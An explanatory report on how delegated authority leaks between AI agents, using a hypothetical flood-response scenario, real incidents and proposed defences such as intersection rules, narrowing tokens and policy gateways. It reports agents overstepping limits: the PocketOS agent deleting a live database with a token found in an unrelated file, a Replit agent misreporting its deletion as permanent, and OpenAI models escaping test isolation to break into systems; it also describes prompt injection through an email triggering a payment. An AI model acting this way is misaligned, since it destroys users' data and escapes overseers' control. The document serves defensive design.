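Surapani and colleagues add that a call that is proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth, because the user may have changed the instructions or the data may have become more sensitive. Asking for approval again at every step would catch such changes, but would add to approval fatigue and encourage people to grant a broad "remember my approval" permission.

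Authority can also leak when one agent starts others. Reid and colleagues describe how a supervising agent can stop while the agents it started keep running without supervision. These orphaned sub-agents still have the authority it passed on to them.

Suppose the coordinator can start helpers, and at 21:00 it starts one to send ambulances round a blocked junction. At 22:00 the incident commander shuts the coordinator down because its reports are out of date. The helper has its own login, so it keeps diverting ambulances after the junction reopens at 22:10. The commander thinks the work has stopped and has no reason to look for the helper. If the coordinator had started three helpers and each had started three more, 12 agents would still be running.

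An agent may also gain authority by starting a new agent. If the system lets it configure the new agent, it can create one with a permission it lacks and ask that agent to act on its behalf.

### The flood with no attacker

Several of these faults can occur together on a bad night. Suppose the emergency service's road tool has an electronic form with a clearance field, where remote operators enter "immediate" when they have cleared an ambulance to use a closed road at once. At first, only operators could fill in the form. Technicians later let the vehicle agent submit it too, so that operators wouldn't have to type out every ordinary detour.

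Triage staff use the same word for a patient who needs treatment first. On the night of the flood, an incident report names a woman at a farm beyond Mill Lane. The following then happens:

1. The triage agent reads her record and recommends that she be ranked "immediate". No clinician has confirmed this yet.
2. The coordinator sends "Immediate: Mill Farm" to the vehicle agent. The message does not mention that the ranking is only a recommendation.
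3. The vehicle agent finds that Mill Lane is the only way to the farm and that it is closed. It takes "immediate" to mean that somebody has approved the journey, and copies the word into the clearance field.
4. The road tool accepts the form, and the ambulance drives into the closed lane.
5. The coordinator asks the defence liaison agent to request a surveillance flight over the lane. It includes the woman's location and the word "immediate" to explain the urgency.
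6. A military officer reads the request, finds it reasonable and approves the flight.

Every local check passes:

| Where the check takes place | Condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | An incident report names the patient | Yes |
| Calls between agents | The coordinator may call the other agents | Yes |
| Road tool | The login is valid and the clearance field contains an accepted word | Yes |
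| Flight request | A military officer has approved the flight | Yes |

Yet no remote operator has approved the use of Mill Lane, and nobody responsible for the woman's record has agreed to send her details to the armed forces. The location and the ranking together reveal that somebody at the farm is badly hurt. The liaison agent disclosed this when it submitted the request, so the officer could not have prevented the disclosure by refusing the flight.

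The road tool failed for the same reason as Tymshare's compiler. Its check was sound until the technicians gave the vehicle agent access to the form, which only operators could use before. The case differs from the usual confused deputy because nobody asked for something they weren't entitled to. The triage agent only ranked a patient, and the vehicle agent treated the ranking as permission.

A better-designed form would have accepted clearance only from an operator's own login, which would have kept the ambulance out of the lane. It would not have protected the woman's location, because the officer's approval was genuine. The officer had authority over the aircraft but not over the hospital's data, and the request combined the two.

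### When the text is hostile

An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses by putting instructions in an email, document or web page that an agent may read and follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues regard it as a form of the confused deputy, because an outsider with no authority gets the agent to use the user's authority.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a side effect, such as a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed the first agent only to read. The payment system then receives a valid login and pays. It can identify the agent that called it but can't detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

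Blocking every outside instruction would make many agents useless. Siu and colleagues point out that a recipe must be able to specify an oven temperature. They therefore count an outside instruction as an attack only if the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This definition allows the recipe's instruction, but it depends on judging reliably what the task includes.

In the flood, all the messages were honest, so removing every attacker would not have helped. An outsider able to file incident reports could also set off the same sequence on purpose.

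### What an agent can reach through others

The coordinator may only read incident reports and call the other three agents, but through those calls it can get patient records read, ambulances rerouted and airspace checked. A review that considered only each agent's own permissions would miss most of what the coordinator can do, and would make it look like the least dangerous of the four.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled this kind of indirect access mathematically. When one program reads a file through a second program that has the right to read it, the model gives the first program that right for an instant and then removes it, so the list of permissions is the same before and after. An auditor who compared the emergency service's permissions at dusk and dawn would likewise find no change, although data had moved between agents all night.

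The number of connections to govern rises quickly. The service's coordinator calls three agents and they call nobody, so there are three links. If all the agents could call one another, each of the *n* agents would have a link to every other:

**Directed links = n × (n − 1)**

Four agents would have 12 links and ten would have 90, counting each direction separately because a request from the coordinator to the triage agent needs different limits from a request the other way. Rules for single links may miss what happens along a chain of calls. Even if no agent appears twice in a chain, four agents can form 60 different chains, and ten can form almost 9.9 million.

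If the permissions and links stay fixed, a computer can work out what an agent might reach by following the links outwards from it and collecting the permissions, without listing every chain. The result is an upper limit on what the agent can do, since the triage agent, for example, may accept only requests for a ranking. The calculation becomes much harder if agents can change the permissions.

### Can anyone prove that a right won't leak?

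Harrison and colleagues represented a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, and each column is something it might use, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the user or program has over that item. Commands check for certain rights and then change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. Commands can also create or remove users, programs and files.

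In this model, a right leaks when a command adds it to a table cell that did not already contain it. Many such leaks are intentional, as when an owner shares a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing trusted users from the table before checking whether the right could still spread.

They proved that no general procedure can answer this question correctly for every such system. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

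1. Each program in the table represents one square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol in that square.
2. The commands change these rights just as the machine's rules change the symbols. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another program.
3. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

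Some restrictions make the question decidable, which means that a procedure can always answer it correctly:

| Restriction | Decidable? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No single procedure works for every system |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No | The restriction does not solve the problem |
| Commands never create users, programs or files | Yes | The answer may take impractically long to find |
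| Each command makes only one change | Yes | Most useful systems need more |

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, banning deletion does not help even if each command checks for no more than two rights. Limiting each command to one change is a severe restriction because a command then can't both create a file and make somebody its owner. Harrison and colleagues called systems with this limit "not terribly realistic".

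Tripunitara and Li later found errors in the 1976 paper, but not in its main conclusion. Their paper, *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected part of the argument about one-change systems, which had wrongly ignored deletions. They also questioned the definition of a leak. If a hospital withdraws a nurse's access at the end of a shift and restores it the next morning, the original definition counts the restored access as a leak. They showed that the general question is still undecidable under a more natural definition, which counts only rights that were missing at the start.

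The result rules out a single procedure for all systems, but designers may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. According to a textbook chapter, *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in 1976 whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

The emergency service can make the question much easier by restricting its agents. If they can't start other agents or create new resources, the number of possible permission tables is finite, though it may still be enormous. With four agents, ten resources and three kinds of right, there are 120 possible entries and more than 10³⁶ possible tables. If only people may change permissions, the table stays fixed between their changes and the service can follow the links, but an agent that discovers it needs another permission must wait for somebody to grant it.

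Even a proof of safety in this sense would not have prevented the failure at Mill Lane. The model covers who holds which rights, but not what a word on a form means. The vehicle agent already had the right to submit the form, so no cell gained a new right. To detect the fault, the service would have had to check where the word "immediate" came from.

### Why an agent is harder to check than a fixed program

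Tymshare's programmers could in principle have examined every place where the compiler wrote to a file. That would have been slow, but the number of places was finite. An agent's calls can't be listed this way, because the model chooses them as it works and may choose different ones for the same request the next day. With ten tools, a task of five calls can follow 100,000 different sequences, even ignoring the values in each call.

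Surapani and colleagues contrast agents with ordinary business programs, which use a known set of resources in a predictable way. In an agent, several steps of planning and reading may come between the user's request and the final call.

The tools available to an agent can also change. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain an email tool, or a supplier may rewrite the description the model uses to choose a tool. Either change can alter what the agent does, even if nobody edits its own code. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public collections, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

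A check outside the model can refuse a call without predicting it, but the same call may be proper in one context and harmful in another. In an example from Siu and colleagues, deleting a file may be tidying up if the user asked for it and sabotage if a stranger did. To distinguish these cases, a checker would need to know which piece of text led to the call. Software does not normally record this, so the checker would have to infer it from the model's workings. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would identify the text, but acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist.

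Testing gives only partial reassurance. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that pass their tests separately can still fail together, sometimes only after many rounds of interaction. They recommend testing the whole system in realistic conditions. Even these tests can miss rare failures. If a harmful sequence occurs once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 independent trial runs have less than a 10% chance of producing it. A new model or tool could also make the earlier results unreliable.

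## Where has leakage been observed?

There are few documented cases of leakage, and some are stronger evidence than others. Accidents show that authority can leak in ordinary work, while demonstrations show only that skilled researchers can make it leak. Desk assessments identify missing safeguards but do not show that their absence has harmed anyone. None of the cases below comes from a hospital or an armed force.

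### A car radio that could reach the brakes

In a 2015 demonstration, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over functions of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a *Wired* reporter was in the car on a highway, according to Fortune (2015). They could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition.

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes a car whose entertainment unit, or radio, was connected to both of its internal networks. One network served functions including the anti-lock brakes and power steering, and the other served comforts such as heated seats. Taking over the radio did not immediately give Valasek and Miller control of the driving functions, but the steering was not on a physically separate network, so the layout did not rule it out. They were eventually able to steer the car through the connection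 that let the radio exchange messages.

The manufacturer, FCA US (2015), acknowledged in a chronology of the case that the car's radio accepted commands from outside sources without authenticating them. The car also had no internal barrier restricting the driving functions to components that had a reason to use them.

Outside testers had told the company about the weakness in January 2014. The company began fixing it in new cars that July, but owners of older cars had to wait a year for an update. The company planned to announce the update through a service bulletin and letters to customers. On 21 July 2015, the day the magazine published its article, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for a safety recall instead. The company agreed two days later without conceding that the weakness was legally a defect.

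The main recall covered 1,416,832 vehicles, and a second one added 7,810 Jeep Renegades. By July 2017 the company had fixed 1,397,612 of the vehicles in the main recall, or 98.6%, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The update made the radio block outside commands by default. The company's chronology lists no change to the radio's connection with the driving networks, so the repair seems to have blocked outside access to the radio without reducing the radio's own access to those networks.

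There is no sign that criminals used the weakness. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking and confirmed none. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017) says that an attack required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The company had an interest in stressing how difficult an attack was, but the regulator's findings are consistent with its account.

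### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent accidentally deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental firms. PocketOS and its hosting provider each published an account of the incident.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, explains that Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a login that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It used an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine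 seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. He did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the widest access possible, covering everything in the customer's account. As a result, a permission Crane meant for web addresses affected stored data, and an agent working on a test copy changed the live system.

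Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have avoided this. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make these options obvious.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where the holder can act, but he does not describe one that allows only changes to web addresses. (A separate login scheme for outside applications does offer finer permissions.) A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live database. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's addresses, a token for the live environment might also have allowed the deletion.

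Railway also applied different safeguards to the same action. Somebody who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the request directly deleted the volume at once, without confirmation. In effect, the deletion was in a lower tier for software than for people. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests. The delay does not stop an agent from deleting a volume by mistake, but it makes the mistake easier to reverse if somebody notices in time.

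The agent's written rules also prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such rules only advise a model, and that the provider's systems have to enforce the limit. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause because the model produced it after the event. UT Austin warns against treating an agent's own report as evidence. The Replit agent described earlier, for example, wrongly claimed that its deletion was permanent.

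The damage to PocketOS was temporary but serious. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars and found that the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Crane was in dispute with his suppliers when he wrote, and Railway was defending its product, so their accounts are most reliable where they agree. They agree that the token allowed far more than its task required.

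The Replit deletion of July 2025 had a similar cause. The same credential worked for both the development system and the live one, so an agent with permission to build the software could also delete live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

### Agents that left their test

In July 2026, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to isolate them during cyber-security tests and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards and took actions that conflicted with their assigned tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’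 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, into how the agents coordinated the attack.

The breach is strong evidence that capable agents can leave the scope of their work without anyone telling them to. It is weaker evidence about tiers, because the agents overcame technical barriers, whereas the PocketOS agent used a valid token that nobody had restricted. A tiered scheme depends on such barriers, but the case does not show how well a scheme works while they hold. The investigators did not assess this either, as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but this is OpenAI's judgement of its own products.

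### What common agent software leaves out

The PocketOS token was too broad because of one supplier's design and one customer's choice. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ask whether the software that developers commonly use to build agents would prevent this kind of fault. They rely mainly on a desk assessment, with some testing.

The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Even then, a sound system should keep the agent within the authority delegated to it. The paper derives eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen credential, an agent that gains permissions its task does not need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

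LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three of the four products examined, are frameworks for building agents. None of them meets any of the requirements by default. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The table gives MCP's ratings.

| Requirement | Does MCP meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Authority can only shrink at each hand-off | No |
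| A credential works only for the agent that received it | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Withdrawn authority stops working promptly | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted program in place of a language model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. They did not test a finished product. The frameworks' makers do not claim to provide authorisation and leave it to whoever builds the agent, so a hospital's system might use LangGraph and still have sound permissions that its own developers added. The hospital would have to ask the supplier what those permissions were.

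Some of the ratings are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Dantuluri and Sundi compare technical standards and rate MCP differently on three of the eight requirements: changing keys, withdrawing authority and keeping a log. They describe that comparison as their own reading of the specifications and invite others to check it.

They also built a broker, a component that issues a narrow credential for each hand-off and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered credentials. In 2,000 simulated hand-offs, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment when the agents shared one broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. That ratio would have been ten times greater if the invented environment had contained 81,000 actions. The more important result is that, with the broker, the sub-agent's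 reach depended only on its task.

The unprotected system that failed against all four threats is a less useful comparison, because Dantuluri and Sundi wrote it themselves and gave it none of the eight protections. Even with the broker, a stolen credential still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. A broker also cannot prevent misuse of an action that the credential allows, such as the vehicle agent's use of the clearance form at Mill Lane.

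Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker for others to test. Their finding about the frameworks has some independent support from a paper they cite, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026). In it, Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe, and found that none of them, by default, checks each call again with its actual values before carrying it out. Such a framework might check that an agent is allowed to use the payment tool but not check the amount or the recipient.

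*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) surveyed 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents and found that more than 40% offered them without any authentication. Some of these servers may provide only public information, such as weather forecasts. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting access, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. The survey does not show how often anyone has used these weaknesses to gain access.

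### What nobody has measured

None of this research measures how often authority leaks in hospitals, armed forces or vehicle fleets. The two database deletions don't establish a rate, because nobody knows how many other agents hold equally broad credentials and have never misused them. Laboratory tests, such as those of SEAgent (an access-control system covered in a later section), measure how often staged attacks succeed, and that rate depends on which attacks the researchers choose.

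None of these cases involves authority passing between medicine, road vehicles and defence. The Jeep's radio and brakes belonged to the same car, and PocketOS's test copy and live database belonged to the same company. Similar faults are reasonable to expect where a hospital's software calls an ambulance service's, since the same kinds of login and tool connect them, but this is an inference from how the software works.

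Counting reported incidents would not settle the question, because publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. Of the 30 reports that NHTSA reviewed after the Jeep demonstration, 26 arrived after the magazine article, and most concerned things such as the radio, navigation or air conditioning. NHTSA did not confirm any hacking.

Leaks that destroy something are also much easier to notice than disclosures. PocketOS noticed its loss almost immediately because its customers could not work. If an agent put a patient's location into a request for a surveillance flight, every system would keep running and the patient might never find out. Armed forces may also keep their incidents secret. Deletions therefore probably make up a larger share of the known cases than of all cases.

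According to The Decoder, METR wants independent inquiries into agents' misbehaviour to establish which models were involved, what the conditions were and which safeguards were active. An inquiry into leakage would also have to establish who issued the permission, what they issued it for and what else it allowed. The public knows this about the PocketOS token only because the founder complained in detail and the hosting company chose to reply.

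## How can authority be narrowed at every call?

Authority leaks along a chain of calls when the last program has permissions that others in the chain lack. One rule prevents this: a call may use only the permissions that every member of its delegation chain holds. If P₁ is the set of permissions held by the person who gave the task, and P₂ to Pₙ are the sets held by the agents that passed it on or carry it out, then:

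**Usable permissions = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ**

The symbol ∩ stands for what the sets have in common. Suppose a clerk may read and book appointments, her assistant agent may read, book and cancel them, and a booking agent may book, cancel and refund them. When her request reaches the booking agent, the call can only book, because that is the only operation all three may perform. Adding another agent to the chain can reduce the set of permitted operations but never enlarge it.

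The rule would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because users had no permission to write to the statistics file either. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and somebody has to decide who may make them.

### Checking every caller in Java

Web browsers of the 1990s ran small Java programs from strangers alongside Java's own trusted library. While a program runs, the computer keeps a call stack, a list of the pieces of code that have started but not yet finished. Wallach and Felten's *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* describes how Java systems checked this list before a sensitive operation, such as deleting a file, and refused the operation if any caller on the list lacked permission. This prevented a stranger's program from using the trusted library to delete a file it had no permission to delete.

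Trusted code could make an exception by declaring that it was acting on its own authority, which stopped the search at that code and left its callers unchecked. For example, a library might do this to load a font for a program that had no right to read files. The library's programmer had to make sure that the program could not choose which file the library opened. Tymshare's compiler could have used such an exception for its statistics file, while the ordinary check still applied to files that users named.

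This method, known as stack inspection, lets components with different levels of trust work together, though Fournet and Gordon, in *Stack Inspection*, found its exact behaviour complex and subtle. It also misses the influence of code that has finished running, because that code leaves the stack while its results remain in use. Suppose a trusted program asks an untrusted add-on for the name of a temporary file and then deletes the file with that name. By then the add-on is no longer on the stack, so the check passes even if the add-on named a file it had no right to delete.

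Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, call stack-based methods "inherently partial" and difficult to use reliably. In their history-based version, code that has finished still counts. The system keeps a current set of rights and reduces it whenever another piece of code runs:

**New rights = current rights ∩ rights of the code that runs**

After a piece of code runs, the program has at most the rights it had before, unless somebody restores them. According to Banerjee and Naumann, this protects callers from the code they call, whereas stack inspection mainly protects trusted code from its callers. The drawback is that running even one harmless piece of a stranger's code can reduce what the whole program may do afterwards. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann warn that this history-based method may stop authorised code from running.

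According to *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), Java 24 permanently disables the Security Manager, the component behind these checks, because developers rarely used it to secure server programs and maintaining it took a lot of work. This is not evidence against the rule itself, but a scheme for agents could also be abandoned if its permissions take too much work to maintain.

### Applying the rule to Mill Lane

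At Mill Lane, the vehicle agent treated the triage agent's ranking as clearance to enter a closed road. To compare what each version of the rule would have done, suppose the duty manager who started the coordinator is also a qualified remote operator. The coordinator may pass on her permissions but not use them itself, and the manager has not considered Mill Lane.

| Member of the chain | May reroute on open roads | May clear a closed road |
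|---|---|---|
| Duty manager | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinator (to pass on only) | Yes | Yes |
| Triage agent (already finished) | No | No |
| Vehicle agent | Yes | Yes |
| **Result if only unfinished callers count** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| **Result if finished agents count too** | **No** | **No** |

Stack inspection would let the ambulance into the lane, because the triage agent had returned its ranking before the coordinator called the vehicle agent, but the history-based version would keep it out.

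The history-based version would also block an ordinary detour round a traffic jam. The triage agent holds no permission over vehicles, and its ranking affects where every ambulance goes, so the vehicle agent could not reroute any of them for the rest of the night. In the earlier example of 500 tool calls, staff would have to make all 56 ordinary detours themselves.

An explicit grant would solve this more safely than giving the triage agent permission to reroute ambulances, which would also let it send road requests of its own. The grant could read: "A ranking that a clinician has confirmed may decide which patient an ambulance collects first, on open roads only, until the incident ends." The vehicle agent could then reroute ambulances again, but still not onto closed roads. The ranking at Mill Lane would not have qualified even for an open road, because no clinician had confirmed it.

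A grant restores authority that the rule removed, so anyone who can write grants can undo the rule. The agents must not be able to write them. The triage team should not approve this grant alone. The person responsible for ambulance routing should approve it, because ambulance crews bear the risk of a bad detour, and the hospital should agree too, because the grant lets a medical ranking leave the triage agent. Zhou and Zhang describe Progent, a permission system for agents that treats such changes differently from ordinary calls by requiring approval before anyone expands its policy.

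### Credentials that can only shrink

A credential can carry the limits that an agent might leave out of a message. South describes two formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder make a more restricted copy of a token without contacting whoever issued it. A Macaroon works roughly like this:

1. The issuer writes down a permission and uses a secret key to compute a signature for it.
2. A holder who wants to add a restriction writes it at the end, then computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction.
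3. The holder passes on the text and the new signature, but not the old one.
4. The enforcement point, which has the issuer's key, repeats the calculation and checks that the request meets every restriction.

The recipient can't remove a restriction, because that would require the earlier signature, which it never had and can't work out. In the flood, the coordinator might hold a token for rerouting any ambulance until midnight. It adds "Ambulance 7 only" and "open roads only" before handing the token to the vehicle agent. The vehicle agent can restrict the token further, for example to the next ten minutes, but can't use it for Ambulance 8.

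Alternatively, the agent can ask a central server for a narrower token at each hand-off, using a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. South notes that this makes permissions easier to control and withdraw but adds delay. This method also needs a connection to the server, which the emergency service might lose in a flood.

Both methods prevent a recipient from widening a token, but neither ensures that the token was narrow enough when it was issued. Zhou and Zhang point out that in some systems a model helps choose the scope, and cryptography cannot correct a bad choice. These tokens also have the same gap as stack inspection. The triage agent never holds the vehicle agent's token, so the triage agent's lack of road permissions does not restrict that token.

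### Naming the agent and the person

An agent often uses a person's login, so the system it calls can't distinguish between them. If a triage agent opened 40 records through a nurse's account, the hospital's log would show that the nurse had opened them. South recommends tokens that identify both the person and the agent. In a JSON Web Token, a common format, the "sub" field can identify the person and the "act" field can identify the agent acting for them. The enforcement point can then limit the call to what both may do, and the log can record who authorised it and which agent made it.

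This works less well when an agent serves several people. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions. The coordinator is such an agent if several dispatchers instruct it during the same incident. It could use only the permissions that all the dispatchers share, but then the most junior one would limit everyone. Starting a separate task for each request would avoid this, as long as the tasks did not share information that only some of the dispatchers may see.

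### Bounded Agents

Tokens can record every agent in a chain, but Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that a record does not narrow anybody's authority. Muruaga, an independent researcher, built a system that narrows it at each hand-off and also keeps a history of what the agents have done. A hand-off combines the limits on the agent that gives the task and those on the agent that receives it:

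**Combined scope = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X is a list of forbidden combinations of actions. The symbol ∪ combines both lists, so a prohibition that applies higher up the chain also applies to every agent further down.

Each task also has six budgets, which limit the length of the delegation chain, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains and the computing cost. To set the damage budget, an organisation scores each resource from 0 to 1. In Muruaga's illustration, a shared team document scores 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and an external email 0.78. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each hand-off. If a person starts with a ceiling of 1, an agent two hand-offs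 away has at most 0.49, so it could edit the document but not open the record or send the email. Earlier actions also use up part of the ceiling.

A gateway outside the model allows a tool call only if it passes six checks:

- The caller has a verified identity in the delegation chain.
- The call is within the agent's scope and budgets and does not complete a forbidden combination.
- The call belongs to the current task and version of the rules.
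- A high-impact call has a valid approval for that exact action.
- The system can record the call in its log.
- The call fits the task that somebody declared at the start.

The second check takes the agent's earlier actions into account, so the gateway can refuse an external email if the agent has already read a confidential file. An attacker might try to get round this by copying the file into a new document and sending that document to a colleague. The rules can forbid this longer sequence too.

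In testing the system, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the test program inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. On InjecAgent, a set of staged attacks, it only checked whether the rules would block the attacker's call.

| Test and type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
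|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating data, such as adding a false calendar entry | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The system did best against attacks that needed a combination of actions. Most direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent succeeded because they needed only one permitted action with harmful details, and the system does not check the details of each call. The system also lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact calls, and by 13.9 points when it refused those calls.

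Muruaga also proved that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome under certain assumptions, including that every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the forbidden list. When an agent attempts the second action of that pair, the gateway blocks it because the first is already in the history.

The proof assumes the list is complete. On InjecAgent, removing one pair from it raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The proof also assumes the gateway decides on one action at a time. If two agents made requests at the same moment, one to read a file and the other to send an email, the gateway might approve both before recording either. The history also covers only one session, so the gateway would not stop an attacker who reads the file in one session and sends it in the next.

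All the benchmarks are artificial, and Muruaga also designed the tests of more adaptive attacks, so the results give little evidence of how often the system would fail in a working organisation. They do support keeping a history as well as checking each call.

At Mill Lane, a ban on combining "read a patient record" with "request a surveillance flight" would have kept the woman's location from the armed forces. It would also have blocked a flight request that contained no patient data, if any agent had read a record earlier in the session. Information-flow labels travel with the data, so they can distinguish requests that contain patient data from those that don't. The ban would not have kept the ambulance out of the lane. An ordinary detour and a closed-road clearance use the same form, so the system would treat them as one type of action unless the service defined two.

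### A policy algebra

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, apply the intersection rule to a wider range of limits. When one agent calls another, the new call gets only the tools and stored data that both may use, the stricter of their security settings, and the smaller of their budgets. If either agent needs a person's approval for an action, the call needs it too, so an agent cannot avoid approval by passing the action to a less restricted agent. The call must also produce every log entry that either agent's rules require.

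The researchers prove that this combination is the least restrictive one that satisfies both sets of rules, so the method adds no limits beyond what those rules require. But it may still be useless, because a triage agent and a vehicle agent have no road permissions in common. The rule for tools, like stack inspection, covers only the agents on the path of a call, so it would not count a triage agent that had already returned its ranking.

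When an agent starts several others at once, they can together exceed its budget even if each stays within it. For example, if an agent with 90 minutes of computing time left starts three helpers, and each may use as much time as its parent has left, the helpers could use 270 minutes in total. Tripathi and colleagues therefore reserve a share of the budget for each helper when it starts. The shares, plus whatever the parent keeps, cannot exceed 90 minutes.

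The test covered 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke a rule, and compared the system with ordinary permissions based on job roles and a list of allowed tools.

| Result | Roles and allowed tools | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions intercepted | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions intercepted by mistake | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Typical delay per check | 38 milliseconds | 71 milliseconds |

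The policy algebra intercepted 798 unsafe actions, but it sent 121 of them to a person for approval instead of refusing them. If people approved all 121 by reflex, the system would stop only about 80% of all unsafe actions.

Most of the 44 unsafe actions that got through involved wrong or missing information, such as a document with the wrong confidentiality label or a tool with no risk tag. Tripathi and colleagues argue that these failures do not contradict their proofs, which assume that the system's information is correct. They are right, but an organisation that adopts the method will still have to keep thousands of labels accurate. The researchers also designed the tests themselves, and parts of their software are unfinished.

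### Where should the check happen?

Something must enforce the intersection for it to be useful. A check near the model has the most information about the task, but a check near the resource is the hardest to bypass.

| Place | Information available | How an agent could avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The task, the plan and recent messages | Run a script, or use a login it has found |
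| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The token, the session's history and the exact request | Reach the tool by another route |
| The resource | The object and its current state | Break or deceive the resource's own controls |

The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request with a token from an unrelated file. A check on the agent's approved tools might have missed the request. The hosting provider could have refused it, but had no way of knowing that the agent's task concerned only a test copy.

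A check far from the resource may also misidentify what a request refers to. For example, the agent's software might allow a detour along Route 4 without any record that part of Route 4 is Mill Lane. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that first identifies the exact object a request refers to. When the operation takes place, ZTAC checks that the operation reaches only that object.

It is usually best to attach the task's limits to the token and let the resource make the final decision. Many older systems can't read such tokens, so South suggests a gateway that checks the detailed token and exchanges it for the simple key the old system expects. The old system must accept that key only from the gateway, because otherwise an agent with a copy of the key could bypass the check.

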